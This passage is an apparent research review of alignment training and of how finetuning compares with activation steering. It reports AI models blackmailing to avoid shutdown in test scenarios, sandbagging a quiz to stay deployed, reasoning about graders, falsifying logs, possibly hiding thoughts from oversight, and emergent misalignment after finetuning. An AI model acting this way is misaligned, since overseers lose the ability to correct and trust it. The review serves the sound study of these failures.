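These conversations made up 5% of the data in an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. A comparison model was trained with the same computing power on ordinary data alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety and health. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

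Overlap between training and test topics doesn't explain the gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour only in health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In a separate comparison, they used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for good behaviour improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore came from what was rewarded, rather than from the conversations alone.

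The trait-trained model refused more often than the comparison model, in 23.9% versus 13.2% of responses on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% versus 1.5% of everyday chats. But Jagadeesh and colleagues found that it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when they counted only prompts that neither model refused.

To find out whether the gains would survive further training, they finetuned the model to give bad medical advice. They did the same to a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Scores fell by these amounts:

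| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to the trait-trained model's other behaviour. This comparison doesn't show that the traits were responsible, because any long run of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. A better-matched comparison used prompts that told the models to play a harmful medical adviser. On five health evaluations, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both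 models responded about equally to a prompt that asked for careful advice, so the trait-trained model had not simply stopped following prompts.

### Explanations compared with good answers

When developers reward good behaviour, the model has to infer what the rewarded answers have in common. Developers could also put the reasons into the training text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared this with training on good answers alone. They wanted to fix a failure of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In tests of this kind, the model has a strong goal and an opportunity to pursue it unethically. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

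The researchers generated similar scenarios, sampled responses, and kept about 10,000 in which the model did not misbehave. Finetuning on these lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%, although every example showed the right action in a situation much like the test. They then sampled new responses with extra system prompt instructions that led the model to discuss its ethics and values, and deleted those instructions before training. The responses still showed the right actions but now also explained them. Finetuning on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data lowered it to about 1%.

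Deleting a prompt before training worked the same way in the honest-code experiment, but there it taught the model a focus on passing tests instead of ethical reasoning. The two results support each other and suggest that the text developers put around a correct answer matters a great deal.

Kutasov and colleagues also built a dataset much less like the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of scenarios in which the model itself faced temptation. The key step was to have Claude rewrite each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values Claude should have. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. This comparison isolates the effect of the explanations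 less well than the one with fixed actions, because the rewriting may have improved the advice too.

The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Its good test results seem to have depended partly on the test's similarity to its training.

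### Training on a written specification

A specification can also serve as training material. In deliberative alignment, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, developers give a strong reasoning model a prompt and the relevant safety policies. The model writes out its reasoning about the policies, then a response. Developers train a model on these examples so that it learns to identify the relevant policies and reason about them without a long list of rules in every prompt.

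Kutasov and colleagues also tried a method closer to pretraining. They trained a model that was not yet an assistant on invented documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, then finetuned it on ordinary chat transcripts. With a large, well-built set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was written to resemble the blackmail test. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations and described how the character set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

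The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions more in line with it and to blackmail less, although a model could memorise a constitution without acting on it. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. They had apparently learned some facts about a character called Claude that they did not fully apply to themselves.

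The gains persisted through reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm, but this is a fairly easy test because those tasks reward the behaviour the documents describe. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

More varied training also helped. The model improved faster on the blackmail-type tests when its simple chat tasks included tool descriptions and more complicated system prompts, even though it never needed the tools. The gain was small but significant.

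Even a steering vector can capture the effect of such documents. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) distilled invented documents based on a constitution into small LoRA adapters and steering vectors. Training included no harmful requests, yet both the adapters and the vectors made models better at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety rules, especially in long conversations. Developers can increase the strength for more protection, but the model then refuses more harmless requests.

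### Choosing which motives a model explores

Reinforcement learning after such training could still replace a good motive with another that earns as much reward. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, propose a way to reduce this risk. By motives they mean high-level features of the character a model is playing, which stay fairly stable from one situation to another and influence what it does. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

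1. During reinforcement learning, a model tries out different actions and also different motives for them.
2. The reward depends on the actions, so motives that lead to equally good actions earn equal reward.
3. Training strengthens motives that accompany successful attempts, so it matters which motives come up.
4. Developers can influence which ones come up without making any high-reward action harder to reach.

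The last step distinguishes this from penalising bad actions. If developers block an action that would have earned more reward, training pushes the model to find a way around the block, possibly by deception. Changing only the motive for an action that is rewarded anyway creates less of this pressure.

Developers could use inoculation prompting or prompts that encourage a certain outlook during training, discard attempts with bad reasoning, or hold the model's activations within a range associated with its usual character. They could also let the model report a broken task. A model that finds a flaw in the tests while trying to help, and can report it, may learn something different from one that treats the flaw as an exploit.

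The toy model from *Physics of RL* gives an idea of how much this could achieve. Suppose 30% of attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and grader mistakes give these attempts 0.1 more reward on average. The log-odds of such reasoning then grow at a rate of 0.3 · 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.021. If developers first reduce the share to 1%, the rate is 0.01 · 0.99 · 0.1, or about 0.001, which is 21 times slower. With a perfect grader, the rewards would be equal and both rates would be zero. So shaping exploration should work well when motives earn equal reward. If grader errors let one motive earn more, shaping exploration only delays that motive, which would still become dominant with enough training.

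Riché and colleagues acknowledge that they have little direct evidence. No experiment has cleanly separated the effect of exploring different motives from the effect of exploring different actions. They also worry that a model could learn to rationalise, consistently producing explanations that cite good intentions while something else drives its behaviour.

### Written reasons as one more output

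Something like this may already happen. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied o3's written reasoning before and after its alignment training. According to a comment on the paper, the model often finds a way to interpret a misaligned action as what its developers really wanted. A grader that checked for good intentions might reward such reasoning because it sounds well-intentioned.

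The same problem affects training on explanations. In the experiments with ethical dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues turned off Claude's extended thinking, so the explanations were part of the visible answer. Training made these explanations more likely in the same way that it makes any other text more likely. The model could have learned to act on the reasons, or learned that a good answer includes a paragraph about integrity. The drop from 15% to 3% shows that the explanations affected what the model did as well as what it wrote, but either lesson could have caused the drop, because a model that has just written that blackmail is wrong is less likely to continue with blackmail, whatever made it write that.

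Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about graders or oversight that lie outside the story of a task. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, the change in metagaming varied widely between tests. In an impossible coding task, it fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In a task that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a task where doing well on a quiz would prevent the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

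The log task most resembles a success, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether o3 came to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Penalising such thoughts wouldn't help, because the model might learn to hide them.

Awareness of graders may also limit what alignment training can teach. Schoen and colleagues (2025) tried to train models out of pursuing hidden goals and found that alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Højmark and colleagues, who cite this result, call the evidence preliminary. A plausible explanation is that a model that thinks about graders can respond to a correction by concluding that this kind of test rewards honesty, and that lesson doesn't apply where the model expects a different test or none. Schoen and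 colleagues also found that o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that this awareness affected how often it misbehaved.

### Changed reasons or better predictions

A result is evidence that a model's reasons have changed only if getting better at predicting the grader would not have produced the same result. Most of the 53 evaluations in OpenAI's study do not meet this condition, because they score broadly the same behaviours that the training rewarded. A model that had only learned what graders like would also have improved on them. The comparison with training for general helpfulness does not rule out this explanation, because only rewarding honesty teaches a model that graders like honesty.

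Evaluations built from real user traffic are somewhat more informative, because they look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these 16 evaluations, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The smaller gain might mean that the model behaves best when it detects a test, or that these evaluations left less room for improvement.

The health-only result is harder to explain by the model getting better at predicting how its outputs will be graded. Learning that graders reward careful medical advice gives a model little reason to expect that a programming test will detect cheating. If it had become better at predicting that test, it might have cheated more. The model may still have drawn a broad conclusion about graders, such as that they all value honesty.

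Anthropic's stories are probably the best evidence for a change in the model's reasons. They are fiction, so they don't directly describe how graders score responses, and training on them involves no reward. The documents about the constitution are more ambiguous evidence because some of them describe what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, which is the information a model would need to predict how Anthropic's graders score responses.

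Researchers could separate the two explanations more directly with the method that exposed o3's conditional honesty, which instils opposite beliefs about graders in two copies of a model. They could apply it before and after training on traits, explanations or stories. If the training changed the model's reasons, the two copies should behave more alike afterwards. If it only taught the model what graders usually reward, the copies should differ as much as before.

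## What finetuning changes inside a model, compared with an activation edit

Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about a grader can show what its outputs depend on, but not what training changed inside it. Within a single layer, finetuning is closely related to adding a steering vector, even though finetuning can alter billions of weights and a steering vector only adds a few thousand numbers to an activation.

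### From a constant shift to one that depends on the input

Many of the steps in a transformer multiply a vector h by a weight matrix W and add a fixed vector b, called the bias:

output = W h + b

If developers steer the model by adding m · v to this output, they get W h + (b + m · v), which is what a model with the bias b + m · v would compute. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, therefore treat a steering vector as a weight update that changes only the bias. The two are equivalent only if developers add the vector at every token, because a bias is the same at every position. The equivalence also holds for a model with no bias at that step, where b is zero.

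Finetuning usually changes the matrix as well. If training adds D to W, the output becomes

(W + D) h + b = (W h + b) + D h

The shift is now D h, which varies with the input. In the simplest case D has rank one, which means that it can be written as D = u aᵀ for two vectors u and a. Then D h = (a · h) u, so the shift always lies along u, and a · h sets its size. Take u = (1, 0) and a = (0, 1), so that a · h is just the second entry of h:

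| Input h | a · h | Shift from the finetune | Shift from the steering vector (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (5, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

A rank-one finetune adds a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. LoRA with rank 8 adds eight such vectors, each with its own input-dependent strength. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a steering vector has 4,096 parameters, rank-8 LoRA has 65,536, and full finetuning has about 16.8 million.

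This extra freedom lets finetuning tie a behaviour to a proxy. For example, if *a* happened to align with the model's representation of being graded, the shift would be large when the model believed it was being graded and small otherwise.

A constant vector can also produce conditional behaviour, because the later layers still respond to the input. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector to make Google's Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. The model got almost every new example right, even though they added the same vector to the last token whether or not the trigger was present. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changed the last token's attention query, so that the token picked up information from the trigger whenever there was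 one.

### What an edit after a block can express

Because each block adds its result to the vector it started from, its output has the form x + W F(x). Here x is the block's input, F(x) is what the block computes from it, and W is the block's output matrix. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare two ways of changing this output:

finetuning: x + (W + D) F(x)

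edit after the block: (I + A)( x + W F(x) )

The identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged, and A is a matrix that the edit learns. Finetuning W changes the computed part but not x. The edit acts on the sum of x and the computed part, so it changes both.

An example with single numbers shows the difference. Let F(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and let W = 1. The edit then multiplies the whole output by a number k.

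| | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original block | 2 | −1 |
| Finetuning W | any value | −1 |
| Edit after the block | 2k | −k |
| Both together | almost any value | almost any value |

Suppose the task needs outputs of 2 and −3. Finetuning W alone can't change the second output, which stays at −1. An edit that multiplies by k = 3 changes the −1 to −3, but it also changes the first output from 2 to 6. Changing W to −1/3 and then multiplying by 3 gives both required outputs, since 3 · (1 − 1/3) = 2 and 3 · (−1) = −3.

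This result applies to one block. Finetuning a whole model also changes the earlier blocks, and therefore x. The edit in the proof is more flexible than a steering vector because its shift depends on the activation.

Adila and colleagues also trained edits of this kind at every layer of four models, using the usual loss on outputs. Their accuracy, averaged over six tasks, was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full finetuning, with at most 0.04% as many trainable parameters. Similar accuracy doesn't have to mean similar internal changes. In *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, Adila and Cooper took a finetuned model and looked for the linear edit that best reproduced how finetuning had shifted its activations. The edited model's output probabilities were often further from the finetuned model's than those of a model edited with ReFT, an older method trained only on outputs.

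Training weights and edits together should help if they can express different things, but at first it hardly did, because early in training the gradient pushed both in nearly the same directions. Adila and colleagues then forced the edit's output to stay perpendicular to that of the LoRA update. The table gives accuracy in percent on school mathematics (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande). The LoRA column shows the better result from the two ranks they tried.

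| Task | Model | Full finetuning | LoRA | Edit alone | Both | Both, kept perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2 | 31.8 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| | Gemma 3 1B | 23.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 24.4 |
| | Qwen 3 4B | 37.0 | 38.3 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| BoolQ | Llama 3.2 1B | 88.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| | Gemma 3 1B | 83.3 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| | Qwen 3 4B | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
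| WinoGrande | Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 | 64.3 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 59.3 |
| | Gemma 3 1B | 51.4 | 51.8 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| | Qwen 3 4B | 83.0 | 84.6 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 83.5 |

Keeping the two perpendicular scored higher than unconstrained joint training in seven of the nine rows. It was the sole best method in three rows, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and tied for best in two. On WinoGrande it always scored lower than LoRA. So the two differ in theory in what they can express, but this had little effect on these scores.

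### Making either change stronger

Strong steering damages a model's text, and one might think that this is a peculiarity of editing activations. Xu and colleagues tested this by multiplying each kind of change by a number m. They did this for steering vectors, LoRA updates and full updates to one feedforward matrix, in a Gemma model and a Qwen model. For each question they took two matched answers, one that shows a trait such as power-seeking and one that does not. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

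preference = log( P₊ / P₋ )

utility = log( (P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋) )

Preference measures how far the model leans towards the trait, and utility is meant to measure whether it still gives a sensible answer. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, preference is 1.1 and utility is −0.4. If a stronger change lowers the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.001, preference rises to 3.4 and utility falls to −3.4.

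All three kinds of change produced curves of much the same shape. Preference rose roughly in a straight line while m was small, then bent and flattened. Utility peaked near m = 0 and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's activations normally stay within a limited region, and that the later layers cannot make good use of activations far outside it. They write this as

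preference = (α m + β) · D(m) + c

utility = β′ · D(m) + c′

where D(m) shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the activations leave that region, and α measures how well the change lines up with the trait.

These formulas usually explained more than 95% of the variation in the measurements, and 83% in the worst case. The fit is less impressive given that the curves are smooth and the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, including those inside D(m). The definition of utility is also odd, since it counts a good third answer as a failure. But the similarity between the curves doesn't depend on the explanation, and it suggests that too large a change does similar harm whether developers make it in the weights or in the activations.

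### Thin changes over existing abilities

Finetuning can change a model much more than adding a vector does, but it may not need to. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that finetuning rarely altered a model's underlying abilities. The model typically learned a small transformation on top of them, which they call a wrapper, that made the abilities themselves seem to have changed. A few steps of further training on a relevant task brought a hidden ability back. Developers who finetune a safe model for an unrelated purpose might likewise undo its safety training by accident.

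*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study of toxicity by Lee and colleagues among the evidence that finetuning often repurposes a model's existing mechanisms.

In some cases, the change finetuning makes is almost exactly a steering vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues studied finetuned models that draw conclusions their training data never stated. For instance, a model trained to pick the riskier of two options, without labels identifying the risky one, could later report that it tended to take risks. They trained a rank-64 LoRA update on a single layer and recorded the vectors it added to the activations, both on a training example and on a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along one line, although an update of that rank could have added vectors in 64 independent directions.

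The researchers then extracted that direction and used it as a steering vector. This reproduced some of the same generalisation, but less reliably. Vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on the tasks without a trigger, probably because the model already represents a concept such as risk and uses it in many places, so strengthening that representation affects all of them. But when the researchers applied LoRA to every layer, the model learned almost nothing that generalised on two of the tasks, so the findings above describe small updates to one well-chosen layer.

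*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that, in mathematical reasoning, trained steering vectors improved models about as much as full finetuning did for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps, as one would expect if those cases needed a shift that depends on the input.

Some of this simplicity may come from narrow training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares finetuned models with the originals on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. Even on random text, the average difference in activations carried information about the finetuning data. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations of a model finetuned on false facts about baking made it respond to a request for a joke about a barista with something like a cake recipe.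 A language model given such clues identified the general aim of the finetuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

The researchers suspect that the constant shift comes from overfitting to what all the training examples have in common. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data mostly removed the shift. They warn that narrowly finetuned models may therefore be poor stand-ins for broadly trained ones, such as chat assistants. Most of the evidence that finetuning makes only shallow changes comes from narrow finetuning, so we may learn little from it about what a long reinforcement learning run does.

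### Emergent misalignment

Finetuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give vicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, 20% of the finetuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For GPT-4.1, the figure after finetuning was about 50%.

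Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance to use in teaching. This model did not become broadly misaligned. They suggest that the intent the training examples seem to imply matters as well as their content.

These experiments show that a narrow set of training outputs does not always determine how broadly a model changes. A model could have fitted the data by writing insecure code and otherwise staying the same. The training outputs were themselves bad, so the experiments are not an example of right outputs for the wrong reason.

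To find out what had changed instead, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They finetuned copies of the model on insecure code and on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, then looked for features that had become more active on 44 test questions. They steered with the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. The feature that most strongly influenced misalignment responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better.

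Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including villains. Strengthening a villain makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss, but it also brings in the villain's views on other subjects. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test questions.

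The damage was also easy to undo. After 35 steps of training on secure code, only 0.1% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned, and the same amount of training on good health advice left 0.5% misaligned. We would expect such quick recovery if the bad training had changed the model only superficially. That inference needs some caution, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found equally fast recovery, then traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training responses. With the lengths matched, training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

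### One direction or several

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment lies largely along one direction in a model's activations. They computed a vector by subtracting the model's mean activations on aligned answers from its mean activations on misaligned ones. According to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

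Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether such models also share components. Attention in each layer consists of several units that work in parallel, called heads. Haseeb and Tahir finetuned a small Qwen model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. In each copy they ranked 368 heads by how far the finetuned version of the head pushed the original model towards misalignment, and three heads appeared in the top five every time. They then replaced the contributions of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

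| Training data | No change | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads matter, but these rates come from only nine prompts, and more than half of the medical copy's misalignment remained. All three training sets also consist of bad advice, so they only weakly test whether the direction is general.

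Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried a wider range of data. They rewrote some datasets in another format while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into functions that return the same advice. They then compared the misalignment directions from different finetunes by their cosine:

| Model | Training sets | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
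| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Removing the wrong direction could even make a model more misaligned. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. The rate fell to 1.30% when Li and colleagues removed the model's own misalignment direction, but rose to 15.28% when they instead removed the insecure-code model's direction.

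This doesn't necessarily contradict the OpenAI result, in which the toxic persona feature was active after training on either code or advice. A mean difference combines everything that separates two sets of answers, so two such vectors could both include this feature and still point in quite different directions. OpenAI also found that the code-trained models had the most distinctive mix of features. Much of emergent misalignment therefore seems to lie along a shared direction in models trained on similar kinds of bad advice, but there is no good evidence for one direction that covers every case.

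Li and colleagues also found that the effect of bad training depends on the prompt. They measured how far each test prompt's activations in the original model were from the average of the training prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less misaligned the finetuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure probably overstates the relationship, since they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. Prompting the original models to act evil did not produce the same consistent pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations recorded before finetuning could predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. Both results are consistent with finetuning acting like a steering vector whose strength varies with the input, though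 a constant vector could also affect some prompts more than others.

Nobody has settled why the training generalises so broadly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) says the explanation "remains contested".

### Who chooses the change

Changing weights and changing activations differ mostly in degree. A constant steering vector is a change to the weights, and a narrow finetune can act much like a steering vector. The more important difference is who or what determines the change. When developers compute a vector from contrast pairs, they choose the trait, even if the vector also captures other differences between the pairs. In ordinary finetuning, they choose the outputs, and gradient descent finds some internal change that makes those outputs likely. The researchers who trained GPT-4o on bad car advice did not specify a toxic persona, and they had to search through 2.1 million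 features to find it.

Using activations does not by itself give people this choice. In one of their tasks, Wang, Engels and colleagues used gradient descent to learn vectors that made Gemma treat a meaningless code name as a particular mathematical function. The obvious candidate for the right vector was the model's activation for the function's real name minus its activation for the code name, and it worked well in early layers. The learned vectors pointed in very different directions from this one, and they also differed considerably from one another when training began from different random starting points. Much of the difference between these vectors may have no effect on later layers, so they could all amount to the same change, but if they don't, the training loss would not show it.

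## How well activation edits work against prompting and finetuning

Developers can choose which trait to change by computing a vector from contrast pairs, but this is of little use if editing activations with that vector works worse than prompting or finetuning the model. Comparisons since 2023 conflict, partly because they use different tasks, baselines and kinds of edit.

### Sycophancy in Llama 2

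In 2023 Panickssery and colleagues tested steering against finetuning on a Llama 2 chat model. Both methods used the same multiple-choice questions about sycophancy, and finetuning changed only layer 15, where the researchers also added the vector. The finetuned models learned the task, giving the target letter on more than 95% of new multiple-choice questions. The researchers then asked for free answers to questions such as whether it is a good idea to pretend to like a friend's dress, and had Claude 2, an Anthropic model, judge them. These are the shares of sycophantic answers:

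| | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Not finetuned | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Finetuned away from sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Adding the vector raised the rate of sycophancy from 8% to 22%, while finetuning raised it only to 12.5%. Together they raised it to 32.5%, more than the two separate gains combined. But developers usually want less sycophancy. When used to reduce it, either method alone brought the rate close to zero, and using both brought no further improvement.

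Turner, who worked on the study, attributed the vector's advantage to what each method learns from the data. Once the model is almost certain to choose the target letter, finetuning learns little more, but the vector can still capture a difference between the activations after the two letters, even if the model would never choose one of them. Finetuning could have found the same vector by changing a bias, but it evidently found something else. Readers suggested also comparing the vector with preference optimisation, which learns from both answers too.

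Turner had also predicted that steering would add to the benefits of finetuning, and people disagreed about whether it did. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had guessed that Meta never trained Llama 2 against obvious sycophancy, and that finetuning would remove it. Finetuning did remove it, and one reader took this as proof that Greenblatt was right. Turner replied that a test on which both methods reduce sycophancy to zero can't show whether their benefits add up, and offered to run a harder one. That reply is fair, but it leaves his prediction about combining the two methods untested.

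The same project's comparison with prompting was weaker. The prompts contained examples of sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers but no direct instruction to avoid sycophancy, and every run already included a system prompt with an instruction to be honest.

Greenblatt wanted to know what problem steering would solve that training could not. Reinforcement learning that keeps collecting new human labels is a strong baseline, he argued, at least for average behaviour that looks good to the people doing the labelling. It falls short when the model never tries the best behaviour or when the labels are wrong. To beat it, a rival method needs one of two advantages:

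- better sample efficiency, so that developers need fewer examples and can afford to label them more carefully
- better generalisation to new situations, so that they can label easy cases and rely on the model to handle hard ones

The Llama 2 experiment is some evidence that steering generalises, because the steering vector carried over from multiple-choice letters to free answers better than finetuning did when the aim was to increase sycophancy. But the experiment compared steering with supervised finetuning of a single layer, which is far from the baseline Greenblatt had in mind.

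### AxBench and later methods

*AxBench* (2025) made the comparison much larger. It tested steering towards 500 concepts on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A typical task is to make the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge while it answers an unrelated request. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), for addressing the request (I) and for fluency (F), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

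score = 3 / ( 1/C + 1/I + 1/F )

If any of the three is zero, the score is zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but one that is fluent and full of bridges and ignores the request scores nothing. The average scores were:

| Method | Score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a learned low-rank edit of activations | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2-billion-parameter model only) | 0.676 |
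| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned edit along one direction | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

The benchmark paper ranks prompting first, finetuning second, and steering far behind. It counts LoReFT as finetuning, but LoReFT is an activation edit under this report's definitions, so an activation edit came second. The large gap is between edits learned from outputs and directions that researchers extract from activations without such training.

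*AxBench* also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, and mean differences were among the best methods on this task. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore still be poor at making a model produce it.

Every part of the steering score comes from the text, so the benchmark measures control over outputs, not over the reasons for them.

Some of the weak results soon improved. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that most autoencoder features either respond to a concept in the input or affect the output, but few do both. Keeping only features that strongly affect the output nearly tripled the steering score on the 9-billion-parameter model. At layer 31 these features beat the other representation-based methods, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the score of the best of them. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation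 Steering for Language Models*, trained edits on preferences between answers and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Steering with a vector adds less computation and memory than steering with a prompt, and people often defend it on these grounds regardless of how well it scores. *On representation steering* (Zhengxuan Wu, 2025) calculates the difference for a typical model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens of context. A 100-token steering prompt adds about 0.06% to the computation and 2.5% to the memory that stores the context, while a vector adds about 0.0002% and 0.02%. Both additions are small, and developers also have to store the vector and build it into their software.

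In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained activation edits, the best of which scored higher than prompting on AxBench, although on the 2-billion-parameter model their answers were less relevant to the request. They measured what a steering prompt does to a model's activations and found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a constant vector has the same strength at every token. They therefore trained the edits to imitate the prompt, using the model's own activation at each token to set the strength of the edit there. They could also train only on cases where the prompt had worked, which gave the edits a chance to outperform it.

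A broader test in October 2026 was less favourable to activation edits. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the same two sizes of Gemma 2. They measured how strongly each method expressed the concept and how it affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness. Every activation edit that expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt also caused more side effects overall. On the larger model, for example, one version of the prompt-imitating edit raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but the other measures got worse by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Stronger edits generally did more damage. The comparison may understate how well some methods work, because every single-layer edit had to use layer 20, and Arad and colleagues' results show that the choice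 of layer can matter a lot.

### Restoring honesty and compassion

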